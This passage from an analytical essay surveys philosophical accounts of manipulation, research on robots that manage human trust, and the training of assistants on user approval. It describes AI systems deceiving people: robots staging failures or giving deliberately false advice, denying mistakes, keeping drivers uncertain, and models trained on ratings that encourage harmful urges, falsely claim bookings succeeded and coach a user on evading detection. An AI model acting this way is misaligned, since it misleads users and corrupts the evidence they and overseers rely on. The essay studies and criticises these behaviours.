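In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as an attempt to influence behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. He included weakness to cover pressure, which in his view is manipulative only when it targets something that leaves the person unable to resist. This explains why the same words can be harmless to one person and manipulative toward another, and why an assistant that knows its user well has more scope to manipulate than a stranger.

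Rudinow's own paper contains an awkward case. A man fakes a suicide attempt, and a police officer takes him to a psychiatric ward and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She sees through the act, but hospital rules force her to admit him anyway. He seems to have manipulated her by changing her situation, without changing any of her beliefs or exploiting any weakness in her. Some philosophers, including Mills, don't count this as manipulation, but an agent that controls a user's calendar could do something similar. If it benefited from keeping the user away from a meeting, it could let other appointments fill that hour without trying to persuade the user to skip the meeting.

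### How the accounts judge the cases

The verdicts below take the cases exactly as described. For Noggle's account, they use the standards that a conscientious developer would hold.

| Account | Delay | Warmth | Selection | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if she doesn't know it holds news back | Yes: she hears the tone but not its purpose | Yes | No |
| Damage to reasoning | No | Yes | Yes | Only if she comes to overrate her progress |
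| Falling short of a standard | Unclear: her belief stays out of date, but for the sake of a fitting emotion | Yes | Yes | Not if the aim is only to encourage |
| Indifference to reasons | Depends on why it waits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Playing on a weakness | No | Yes, if trusting a kindly voice is a weakness | Only through deception, or if the facts target a weakness of hers | No |

*Warmth* is manipulative on nearly any account. Whether *Delay* is manipulative depends largely on the assistant's reason for waiting, which the woman can't see. It may wait because a calm person takes in bad news better, or because upset people give it low ratings. Small changes in the facts also matter. If the landlord had offered a second flat to whoever replied by noon, the delay would have deprived her of a choice and would be manipulative on the account based on damage to reasoning.

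*Schedule* shows where the indifference account is too broad. Praise that arrives after every fifth exercise is given regardless of the work, but a learner who knows this and finds it cheering has little to complain about. Even so, indifference seems the most useful starting point for judging a trained agent, because it doesn't require finding a hidden purpose. It works better when combined with evidence that the influence makes people's judgment worse.

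Several philosophers doubt that manipulation has a single definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that none of the features usually listed is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. In 2025, Noggle tried again to unite trickery and pressure, arguing that both work by inducing a mistake. In the case of pressure, the mistake is choosing against one's own better judgement. Anne Barnhill argues that, for many purposes, whether an influence counts as manipulation matters less than which of its features prompted the charge and whether that feature is objectionable. Her more practical approach is probably the right one for assessing software.

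### Why it is wrong

Manipulation often harms people, but it can also benefit them and still seem objectionable, so harm can't fully explain what is wrong with it. Many philosophers argue that it undermines autonomy. Sarah Buss replies that the target of manipulation still makes a choice, and that people choosing autonomously would not always reject manipulation, since courtship is full of it. Defenders of the autonomy view can answer that false information leaves people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen, which reduces their autonomy in one sense.

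Renzo argues that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator uses a person's own reasoning as a tool. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation has no special wrongness and is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Whichever of them is correct, manipulation is commonly presumed to be wrong. Special circumstances can cancel that presumption, as in a game where everyone expects bluffing, and a serious enough need can outweigh it.

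### The question of intent

Noggle, Hanna and Renzo all hold that a manipulator must act intentionally, which makes it hard to say whether software can manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different notifications and screen designs and keeps whatever increases use of a platform. The algorithm could easily settle on influences that people would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. But if manipulation requires intent, the algorithm may not be manipulating anyone. Some philosophers therefore call such influence "manipulation-like", or allow that technology manipulates in a looser sense.

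Even among people, manipulation requires less intent than it seems to. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Joan's behavior seems manipulative, though she doesn't consciously intend to cause guilt.

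*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that accounts of manipulation based on trickery work well when a person uses a model to commit fraud but badly when the manipulation comes from the model itself, and that the second danger may prove much greater. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing an intention to the system based on what its designers wanted, what the product is for, what the user intends, or what effects were foreseeable. Foreseeability is closer to negligence than to intention. A test based on it would cover a company that trained an assistant to increase return visits and never checked why people were coming back.

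Carroll and colleagues define intent without reference to minds. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They use this definition to separate systematic patterns from accidents, such as a harmful message that a system tries once, at random, during training. They insist that the definition does not reduce designers' responsibility.

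Measuring intent in this sense requires knowing what the system predicts and what it values. One proposal counts a result as intended only if the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. Researchers cannot inspect the relevant predictions in a language model. A more promising approach is to change the circumstances, as in the test with the user who is about to close their account, and see whether the system adapts to preserve its influence.

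Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, objects that even this "as if" intent raises most of the same difficulties as actual intent. A system may push people consistently in one direction even if its behaviour doesn't fit any coherent set of aims. An assistant that flatters from trained habit could therefore fail the test for intent, though its users would be no better off.

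### Incentives, covertness and harm

Intent is one of four axes that Carroll and colleagues use to characterise manipulation by AI systems. They don't claim that the four together define it.

An investigator can look for *incentives* by drawing one of Everitt and colleagues' causal influence diagrams. The diagram must cover the whole training process, because a model may, for example, learn manipulative lines from novels, which its reward would not show. The diagram is also hard to draw, because someone has to decide where a person's beliefs end and their preferences begin, and the system's own internal categories may not match either one. Even an accurate diagram doesn't show whether a system manipulates people, since it may fail to act on an incentive or may manipulate by chance without one.

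*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people, but they may be mistaken about how the system works, and the question itself can prompt them to agree that the system changed them. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, assuming that understanding leaves less room for hidden influence. It is unclear what people need to be aware of. The woman in *Warmth*, for example, knows that she is talking to a machine and can hear its tone, but she doesn't know how often it is wrong about tax.

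*Harm* requires a comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared. Comparing them with their earlier state isn't enough, because people change anyway and many changes are good, such as learning something from the news. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate the "natural shifts" that would occur without the system. But for a recommender, "without the system" could mean a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed, and each gives a different answer. The natural shift might itself be toward greater political polarisation. Choosing a comparison therefore involves a value judgement about which changes are acceptable.

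One way to reduce the dependence on outsiders' values is to ask users how they want to be influenced, and later whether they approve of the change. For example, a company could ask people how much time they would like to spend on its platform next month. Carroll and colleagues note that the company has a conflict of interest if they answer "less".

### Judging by what people would endorse

Tarsney proposes judging a statement by its effect on the person, regardless of the system's aims. A statement is *deceptive* about a question if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where they have been shown all the available relevant information and given enough time to think. It is *manipulative* about a choice if it tends to move their behaviour further from what they would endorse under the same conditions.

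These conditions are only semi-ideal because they deliberately don't require the person to reason well or draw the right conclusion. Researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they think, whereas requiring perfect rationality would invite evaluators to substitute their own opinions. The word "endorse" matters because a fully informed person has no need to look anything up, but might still advise their less informed self to do so.

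For a yes-or-no question, a statement is deceptive if it moves someone's confidence further from where it would be if they were better informed. In *Selection*, suppose the woman starts out 30 per cent confident that the yearly plan is cheaper for her, and would settle on 20 per cent after seeing all the prices and thinking it over. If the four facts raise her confidence to 70 per cent, they are deceptive, because she was 10 points from her better-informed view and is now 50 points from it. A message that frightened her down to 5 per cent would also be deceptive, since it would leave her 15 points away, even though it pushed in the right direction. For choices, the test is whether she would think, once better informed, that the statement led her to do something worse than what she would have done without it.

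Tarsney doesn't think manipulation has to be covert, since people can recognise an advertisement as manipulation and still be swayed by it. He also rejects tests based on whether an influence bypasses deliberation, because someone might follow a thoroughly trustworthy adviser without deliberating, which he thinks need not be wrong.

A direct test would compare what people believe or choose before exposure to a system, after exposure, and after considering the question at length with good information. It would need many people and a wide range of questions. Tarsney estimates that testing a single model would take thousands of hours of work, and companies can produce customised variants far faster than anyone could test them. He concludes that AI systems trained to detect misleading statements will need to do part of the testing.

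The definition has gaps, as does the measurement. Tarsney uses "available" to mean available to humanity as a whole, chiefly through public records. This suits political claims better than a personal assistant, whose relevant facts may be in the user's inbox. The definition covers statements, so it doesn't cover the silence in *Delay* unless the assistant says something like "no news today". It also covers only effects on beliefs and choices, so an agent that made its user anxious or dependent would fall outside it unless this also changed what the user believed or did.

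It also fails to count an influence as manipulative when the manipulator gets lucky. If the woman used the service every day and the yearly plan suited her, the same four facts would not count as manipulative, even though the assistant would have sent them either way. This account is a reasonable way to measure damage to users, but not to judge the assistant. The indifference account is better for that because it concerns how the assistant chose the facts.

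### What follows from there being no neutral reply

Some defenders of deliberate influence argue that steering people can't be wrong, because it is unavoidable. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate. Patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate, and if the surgeon gives both figures, one has to come first.

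The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway train on his way to a job interview. He notices a rival for the job standing by the door and bumps him out onto the platform just as the door closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse this bump.

The argument from inevitability does show that "no influence" can't serve as the standard of comparison. Anyone who says that an assistant's tone made a user too trusting has to say what tone they are comparing it with. A flat, hesitant voice also influences trust, and might lead people to ignore good advice. Carroll and colleagues face the same problem in saying what counts as the absence of a recommender.

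One possible baseline for an agent is the reply it would have given if the effect on the user's state had not influenced its choice. That reply would still have a tone and an order, and might even mislead by accident, but comparing it with the actual reply would show what the agent changed to manage the user. In *Warmth*, the agent added the accountant's manner, and in *Selection* it presumably removed a price. The surgeon can make the same comparison by asking whether the order of the two figures would change if the hospital were paid for each operation.

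## Managing trust

Some of the most explicit attempts to manage a person's state of mind come from robotics, where engineers model how trust changes and let a robot plan around it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) begins with a problem from one of the team's own studies, in which a robot arm and a person cleared a table together. The arm could lift everything on the table, but people new to the robot stopped it from moving the wine glass because they were afraid the glass would break.

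### How a robot plans around trust

The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it carry on or steps in and picks up the object. The team earns 1 point when the robot clears a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It loses nothing if the robot drops a bottle, but it loses 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass. The team scores 0 when the person steps in, so it misses out on points if the robot would have succeeded.

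The person's decision could depend on everything that has happened so far, which would make planning extremely hard. Chen and colleagues replace that history with a single number, trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot can't observe this number, so it keeps a probability for each level and updates the probabilities when it sees what the person does. Engineers call this kind of problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, and Chen and colleagues call their version the trust-POMDP.

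The robot needs a model of how events change trust. If trust was θ before an attempt with outcome e, the model draws the new level of trust from a normal distribution with mean α_e θ + β_e. Each outcome, such as a success with a bottle or an intervention on the glass, has its own α and β.

It also needs to predict how trust affects behaviour. The model turns trust into the person's belief b that the robot will succeed with a given object. The person then lets the robot carry on with probability S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure), where S is a curve that converts any number into a probability. For the glass, this is S(12b − 9). Trust affects the person's decision much more for the glass than for the bottles. A person who thinks the robot has a 60 per cent chance of success will let it lift the glass 14 per cent of the time, and one who thinks it has a 90 per cent chance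 will do so 86 per cent of the time. For a bottle, the same change in belief raises the figure only from 65 to 71 per cent.

The researchers estimated these relationships by having 222 people watch videos of the robot online and rate their trust after each step. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, with larger falls when it had been high. A model in which trust affects interventions fitted the data only slightly better than one without trust, despite having more parameters (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40, where higher is better). This is modest evidence that trust, represented as a single number, affects what people do.

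The reward contains no term for trust, but the robot can still have an instrumental control incentive on it, because trust affects later reward.

### The table-clearing experiments

In the online experiment, 201 people worked with one of two robots, neither of which ever failed. One robot took people's trust into account when planning, so it began with the bottles and left the glass until last. The other ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first, beginning with the glass. People intervened less often with the trust-planning robot, by 31 per cent on the glass and 54 per cent on the can. In the laboratory, 20 people did the task with a real robot arm. They intervened on the glass 71 per cent less often with the trust-planning robot, and nobody intervened on the can. Teams with the trust-planning robot scored significantly higher in both experiments.

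Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups as the task went on. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early successes, since people who let the other robot lift the glass at the start came to trust it much more. The advantage seems to have come from people trusting the robot enough when it reached for the glass. A fixed rule of starting with the easy objects might have worked just as well, but the experiments did not include one.

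Little in this policy is objectionable, because the robot's successes were real and people drew a correct conclusion from them. However, lifting a plastic bottle is weak evidence of skill with a wine glass. A robot that was bad with glasses could also begin by lifting plastic bottles, and probably would if its developer rewarded it for being left alone to work.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass nine times out of ten. If nobody stops it, an attempt scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the team does better when the person intervenes. The robot, when limited to its ordinary actions, reaches for the glass first, when trust is lowest.

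The researchers next gave the robot the ability to fail deliberately and cut the reward for clearing a bottle to 0.3. The best policy now starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, the robot infers that trust is already low and reaches for the glass next. Otherwise, it infers that trust is high, fumbles the bottles on purpose and leaves the glass for last, by which time the person is likely to stop it.

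The smaller reward for bottles makes this trick much more attractive. Fumbling all three gives up 0.9 points, so it pays if it raises the chance of an intervention on the glass by about 12 percentage points. At the original reward it would give up 3 points and need to raise that chance by about 38 percentage points. (This ignores discounting and assumes the person would have let the robot lift every bottle.)

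For comparison, the researchers simulated a robot that maximises trust. It reaches for the glass first, partly because the person will probably intervene before it can fail, and partly because an early failure reduces trust less than a later one. Over 10,000 runs, the performance-maximising policy scored −1.36 on average and the trust-maximising policy −1.65. Maximising trust is therefore a poor goal even for a designer who cares only about task performance.

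Some later papers credit this result to the experiments with people, but no participant worked with a robot that failed on purpose. The simulated partner had no way of finding out that the failures were deliberate. The robot also had to reach for every object on the table, although a robot that breaks nine glasses out of ten should presumably not reach for them.

### Advice that people are meant to disobey

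In the simulation with the unreliable robot, lowering the human's trust also made that trust more accurate. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) found that the same kind of planning can make trust less accurate. They simulated a search of 15 sites, in which a robot scans each site for threats and advises its human partner whether to put on heavy protective gear. Wearing the gear wastes time if the site is safe, and going without it leads to injury if the site is dangerous. They calculated trust as good experience divided by total experience, where correct advice adds 10 to the good experience and wrong advice adds 20 to the bad.

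The partner follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust. The results depend on what the partner does when they reject the advice. In one version they use their own judgement, and in the other they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

Suppose trust is 0.3 and the robot detects a likely threat. If it recommends the gear to a contrary partner, they wear it 30 per cent of the time. If it says the gear is unnecessary, they wear it 70 per cent of the time. A robot optimised only for the mission will therefore give the false advice. The partner then finds the threat and sees that the advice was wrong, so their trust falls and false advice works even better the next time. When the robot detected threats accurately and trust started at 0.33, trust ended at 0.22 on average. The robot had no incentive to mislead partners who fall back on their own judgement.

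No people took part in this study. Psychologists have reported that people use reverse psychology on one another, but this doesn't show that people who distrust a machine reliably do the opposite of what it says. When trust started low, a robot that wrongly assumed its partner would do the opposite did worse, averaging −809 points, compared with −711 for a robot that correctly expected its partner to use their own judgement.

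Guo and colleagues tried to stop the robot from giving false advice by adding a *trust-seeking reward*, a bonus that starts at about 30 points and shrinks to almost nothing by the last site. The robot then gave honest advice in most situations, but it still misled distrustful partners at the last site, where it had no future trust to gain. For contrary partners who began with low trust, the bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but lowered the mission score from −768 to −833. When trust began at 0.67, the bonus lowered the score by only about 3 points.

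The name of this reward is misleading. The robot earns it when its advice matches what the site turns out to contain, so the reward is for accuracy. A reward for trust itself would have the same effect only if accurate advice were the only way to raise trust.

Two later papers developed the idea. Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, simulated the card game Cheat, with a robot that secretly knows whether the opponent is cheating and advises its teammate when to challenge. Trained only on the team's results, it too learned to give distrustful teammates the opposite of the right advice, and the researchers added trust to its reward to discourage this. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, limit how much such a term can reduce task performance. They assign a value Φ to each level of trust and add γΦ(new trust)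 − Φ(old trust) to the robot's reward at every step, where γ discounts the future. When the steps are added up with the same discounting, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the first and last levels of trust. A designer can then choose Φ to keep the loss in performance below a chosen limit, but this doesn't ensure that the robot deserves the trust it gains.

### Keeping drivers uncertain

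A robot can also benefit from keeping people unsure how it will behave. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) describes an autonomous car that repeatedly has to merge in front of the same human driver. If the car always gives way, the driver learns this and stops letting it in. Earlier controllers solved the problem by making the car unpredictable, because drivers who can't tell what it will do tend to hold back.

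The BAIT controller estimates how strongly the driver expects the car to yield. It then chooses manoeuvres to minimise a weighted cost, β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost. The influence cost is low when the driver is uncertain, and the trust cost is low when it is clear what the car will do. The controller always keeps risk within a strict limit. An adaptive version starts by behaving transparently, but becomes unpredictable for a while if fewer than three of its last five merges have succeeded or if the driver seems to expect it to yield.

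Thirty people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive through 20 simulated merges with each of three versions. The adaptive version held drivers back about as well as the one that was always unpredictable. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for trust in the car's safe behaviour was 5 for the transparent version, 3 for the adaptive one and 2 for the unpredictable one. Mun and colleagues describe the adaptive version as mitigating the loss of trust. It did so compared with the unpredictable version, but at least half of the drivers still rated it below the midpoint.

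In simulation, a car that merged firmly every time did no better than the polite one. But the researchers had programmed their simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when they could predict the car, so this result largely follows from their assumptions. The study with real drivers didn't include an openly assertive car.

Keeping an intention secret isn't lying. Tennis players do it when they serve, but their opponents have agreed to play. The other driver has made no such agreement and isn't even the car's user. Drivers also keep one another safe by being predictable. A policy that works by preventing another driver from predicting what a car will do seems hard to defend when its main benefit is that the car can merge more easily.

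### What to say after a failure

Besides acting and giving advice, robots can influence trust by explaining their mistakes. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) asked people to run simulated medicine deliveries in a hospital. In each of 60 rounds, a participant either sent a robot on its own or steered it by remote control. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time when sent alone. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a longer one that described a remedy, an apology with a promise, or a denial that it had made a mistake.

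The researchers modeled trust as either high or low and inferred it from each participant's choices. Using data from 16 people, they estimated how each message affected trust after a failed delivery.

| Message | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

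Denial was best at preventing a loss of trust, and the long explanation was best at restoring trust already lost. An actual success was more effective than any message, with a 0.21 chance of turning low trust into high. With so few participants, the small differences in the table may be due to chance, and *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) cites a review that found no repair method best overall. Each round also introduced a robot with a new name, so participants could not see the same robot make excuses twice, and denial might do much worse in longer use.

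Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault, but see no ethical problem with a truthful denial. The long explanations should be truthful too. In one, the robot said that a member of staff had cleaned the camera lens, "so this won't happen again", but the chance of failure stayed at 25 per cent throughout the experiment.

The scoring raises a further doubt about whether trust was worth repairing. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned 30. At a 75 per cent success rate, sending the robot alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, much less than 30. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87 per cent of the time for this to be the better choice. Participants may reasonably have preferred to avoid the effort of steering, but if they wanted points, as their instructions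 told them to, a message that kept their trust high encouraged them to keep making the lower-scoring choice.

### Maximum, sufficient or calibrated trust

A designer who manages trust has to decide how much to aim for. *Maximum* trust is easy to measure and suits a company that wants people to use its product more, but aiming for it gives the designer a reason to hide failures. *Sufficient* trust is as much as the task requires. *Calibrated* trust, Lee and See's standard, matches what the system can do.

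Webb and Hunt argue for sufficient trust, which they call *trust satisficing*. They write mainly about search and rescue, where people may have to work at short notice with robots they have never seen. How much trust is sufficient depends on the situation. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs less trust than an unreliable drone flying near civilians. If trust falls short, the team can raise it, for example by having the robot explain itself, and it can lower excessive trust with timely warnings about the robot's limits. It can also reduce the trust the task requires by giving people more control over the robot.

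To do this during a mission, the software would estimate trust from behaviour, such as how often people override the robot. In an earlier experiment with 22 people, Webb, Hunt and others found that changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. The full framework remains a proposal, and its measures of trust need much more testing.

The three aims give different instructions in the case of the wine glass.

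| Situation | Maximum trust | Sufficient trust | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary person, robot that never drops the glass | Raise trust | Raise it until the person lets the robot lift the glass | Raise it to match the robot's record |
| Trusting person, robot that usually drops the glass | Keep trust high | Warn the person or give them the glass to carry | Lower trust in the robot's handling of glasses |
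| Wary person, robot that usually drops the glass | Raise trust | Give the person the glass to carry | Leave trust as it is |

Giving people more control is the most attractive part of the satisficing approach because it changes the task rather than the person's mental state. However, a trust threshold set by the mission doesn't account for whether someone's distrust is justified. A firefighter who distrusts a faulty robot is right to do so, even though the plan requires more trust. Webb and Hunt would probably reduce the robot's autonomy then. But raising trust with an explanation will often be easier than finding a person to take over, so designers would need a rule against using such explanations when the distrust is justified.

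Calibration avoids this problem but requires much more information. Someone has to know how reliable the robot is at each task, and the person's trust has to vary accordingly. Even when trust is calibrated, the person has to consider the stakes. Someone who knew exactly how reliable the delivery robot was should still have steered it by hand to earn the most points.

None of these aims is the same as maximising performance, even though the performance-maximising robot in the table-clearing simulation appeared to calibrate trust. It lowered trust because doing so saved points. The robot that advised on protective gear was also saving points, and it led people to distrust a machine that assessed the danger well. A designer who wants calibrated trust needs to require it explicitly, because good performance won't reliably produce it.

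### Is a staged failure a deception?

The robot that fumbles bottles on purpose makes its partner's trust in its handling of glasses more accurate. But Chen and colleagues' model represents trust as a single number, so the staged failures lower trust in everything the robot does. Suppose the person thinks the robot is 95 per cent reliable with bottles and 90 per cent reliable with glasses, when the true figures are 100 and 10. After the staged failures, they put both at 50 per cent. Their error about glasses has fallen from 80 points to 40, but their error about bottles has risen from 5 points to 50. If Tarsney's test covers actions as well as statements, then by that test the robot has deceived the person about bottles in order to make their belief about glasses more accurate.

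When the robot stages a failure, it also deceives people about why the bottles fell. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them on purpose and that trust depends mainly on how able the robot seems. The policy works only while people believe the robot won't deceive them, and the policy makes that belief false. Someone who discovered the deception would have to wonder whether every later failure was deliberate. People need honest evidence of the robot's failures to judge how much to trust it, and staged failures would make that evidence unreliable.

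The robot could instead say "I often drop glasses". If the person believes this and puts the chance of success at 10 per cent, the chance that they will let it lift the glass is less than 0.1 per cent under the model. If they only half believe it and settle on 50 per cent, the chance is still only about 5 per cent. The warning also doesn't change how well they expect the robot to handle the bottles. The researchers staged failures because the arm in the experiments couldn't speak. But Webb and Hunt suggest lights and sounds for robots of this kind, and even a printed label would have helped.

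One defense of staged failures is that people ignore warnings and learn from experience. This is plausible, and none of these studies compared warnings with staged failures. But the robot could provide the experience openly by announcing a demonstration and then dropping a plastic cup. If the person ignores that too, the robot can refuse to touch the glass. It is hard to think of a realistic case in which only a staged accident would prevent a real one.

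Suppose a writing assistant notices that its user has stopped checking its work. It would have little excuse for planting a mistake in a draft to make them more careful, because the user might miss the mistake and send the draft. The assistant could instead point to the figures it is least sure of and ask the user to check them.

### Aiming at trustworthiness instead

These difficulties suggest that developers should concentrate on making systems trustworthy and let trust follow. An agent that isn't trying to influence how much its user trusts it has no reason to deny its mistakes or make them deliberately. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) provide much of the groundwork for this view in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* They argue that trust is desirable only when its object deserves it. Whether an AI assistant deserves trust depends on how competent the assistant and its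 developer are, and on whose interests they serve. A highly capable assistant can still be untrustworthy if its developer gains from giving bad advice. They want evidence about the assistant's design, the company's practices and the work of outside bodies that provide oversight.

Some philosophers think we can rely on a machine but not trust it, because trust involves expectations about motives and commitments, which machines lack. Manzini and colleagues reply that people often experience their relationship with an AI system as one of trust, even when they know it is a machine, and that this can make them vulnerable. They also point out that trust in a system may partly be trust in the people who made it.

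The more practical objection is that people don't always trust a trustworthy system. Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust in something that really is trustworthy from trust that is reasonable on the available evidence, and trust can be one without being the other. On the table-clearing scores, a person should let the robot lift the glass only if they think it is at least 75 per cent likely to succeed. Someone who has never seen the arm lift anything has no reason to think so. Their distrust is reasonable, but the team loses points because the arm is reliable. Manzini and colleagues note that low trust in capable assistants could likewise lead people to miss improvements in their productivity or their jobs.

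This objection shows that developers need to give people evidence, but it doesn't justify managing trust by whatever method works. A useful test is whether the developer would provide the same evidence if it made the system look bad. A count of glasses lifted and broken passes if the developer would publish it whatever the count showed. An easy demonstration fails if the developer chose it to impress people, even if the robot works well.

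Users also need less trust when they have what Manzini and colleagues call *confidence*, which rests on outside rules and safeguards and doesn't require beliefs about anyone's motives. A patient may know nothing about a doctor's character but feel confident because the profession is licensed. When a company's interests may conflict with its users', enforceable guarantees seem a better basis for relying on an assistant than any impression the assistant makes.

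### Trust in language agents

In Chen and colleagues' model, only the outcome of the robot's last attempt can change trust, but language agents can change it in other ways. Manzini and colleagues review evidence that people trust machines more when they behave like humans, and that this behaviour may compensate for low reliability. Similarly, the delivery study found that different words after the same kind of failure had different effects on trust. As in the *Warmth* case, a language agent can sound confident whether or not its answer is right.

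Feedback on a conversational agent's advice is also worse. People can see immediately when a robot drops a glass, but someone who takes bad advice about a pension may not find out for years, and may never trace the loss to the assistant. The trust-seeking reward improved the simulated robot's advice because each site soon revealed whether the advice was correct. If developers rewarded a conversational agent for trust without such a check, it could earn the reward through tone alone.

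People might be harder to mislead if they helped to build the agent. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) tested this with 12 people in the UK, using agents meant to represent their preferences about household energy. Each participant answered a survey about their values, personality and home. A language model turned the answers into a written description, which the participant corrected in an interview while trying out the agent. Later, the participant and the agent separately answered questions about five situations, such as when to charge an electric car and whether interruptions to the power supply were acceptable.

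Most participants thought that their agent represented them well, and some felt that it expressed their preferences better than they could. But when participants and agents answered separately, their agreement was mixed. The agents were more decisive and abstract than the participants, and much more like one another. Fell argues that taking part in the design can act as an "overtrust engine", increasing trust while hiding where the agent and the person differ.

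One likely reason is that correcting a description gives people good evidence about its accuracy but not about how a model will use it. A person can agree with every line of a description of their values and still not know how the agent will choose an electricity tariff.

The study is small and has no comparison group, so it can't show that participation caused the trust. Participants might have trusted an agent just as much if somebody else had prepared it from their survey answers. Many people also have no firm views on energy, so some of the disagreement may reflect preferences that were still forming. But this makes the participants' approval less reassuring, because a person without a settled preference may adopt the agent's confident answer and then see it as their own. At the start, all of them wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with explicit permission, and some expected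 to give it more independence as it earned their trust. If working on the agent increases their trust faster than it improves the agent's match with their preferences, they will give it that independence too early.

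## Rewarding agents for users' approval

Fell's participants approved of energy agents that did not reliably give the answers the participants would have given themselves. Developers of conversational assistants collect data on users' approval on a far larger scale, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and choices between two replies, and use it to train the assistants.

### From a rating to a reward

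An assistant begins as a language model that has learned to continue text. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual next steps. People judge the model's replies, and developers train a second model, the *preference model*, to predict those judgements. Its predictions then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers now also train on text generated from written principles, but human feedback is still central.

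In a common version, the preference model scores each reply, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is S(score of A − score of B), where S again converts any number into a probability. If 73 per cent of raters prefer a flattering reply to an honest one, the flattering reply scores about one point higher, whatever the raters' reasons.

Developers rarely reward agents for approval alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several qualities that the company's reward signals are meant to measure, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes the finished model.

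For a long time, paid raters made most of the judgements. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain why companies are increasingly interested in using their customers' ratings instead. These ratings cost nothing and keep arriving after release, and a model trained on them may suit individual users better and keep them on the platform for longer.

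### Where pleasing and serving separate

Approval ratings can reward flattery when users give them before seeing how the advice turns out. A user who asks an agent about a savings plan and rates the reply straight away is likely to approve of a flattering one. The plan may not fail until months later, and users rarely go back to change a rating.

Williams and colleagues describe several reasons users' ratings can be unreliable. People like to have their views confirmed. They rate a reply before they know its consequences, and they often can't see what the agent did. A few may reward bad behaviour on purpose.

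A preference model that perfectly predicted people's ratings would also predict their mistaken ratings. Training an agent to score well on that model may then produce more effective flattery than any the raters saw.

Paid raters make many of the same mistakes as users, but a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share. When users do the rating, the model is talking to the person who will judge it, and may have months of notes about them.

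### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested the effects of training on such ratings, using language models in place of people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and built four settings in which a bad reply could get a good rating.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge to drink, gamble, steal or do something similar | To encourage the urge |
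| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, which the booking tool fails to process | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | Doubts about trying something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | A question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the user model gave 7 a probability of 60 per cent and 8 a probability of 40 per cent, the reply's rating was 7.4.

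In each round of training, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. They repeated this with the updated model until ratings stopped rising.

The original model behaved well apart from some lapses when giving advice on harmful actions, and the training method could find new strategies only through random variation in the replies. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a lottery habit who was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid detection. Training had similar effects on three sizes of Gemma-2,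 the largest with 27 billion parameters.

### Two users in a hundred

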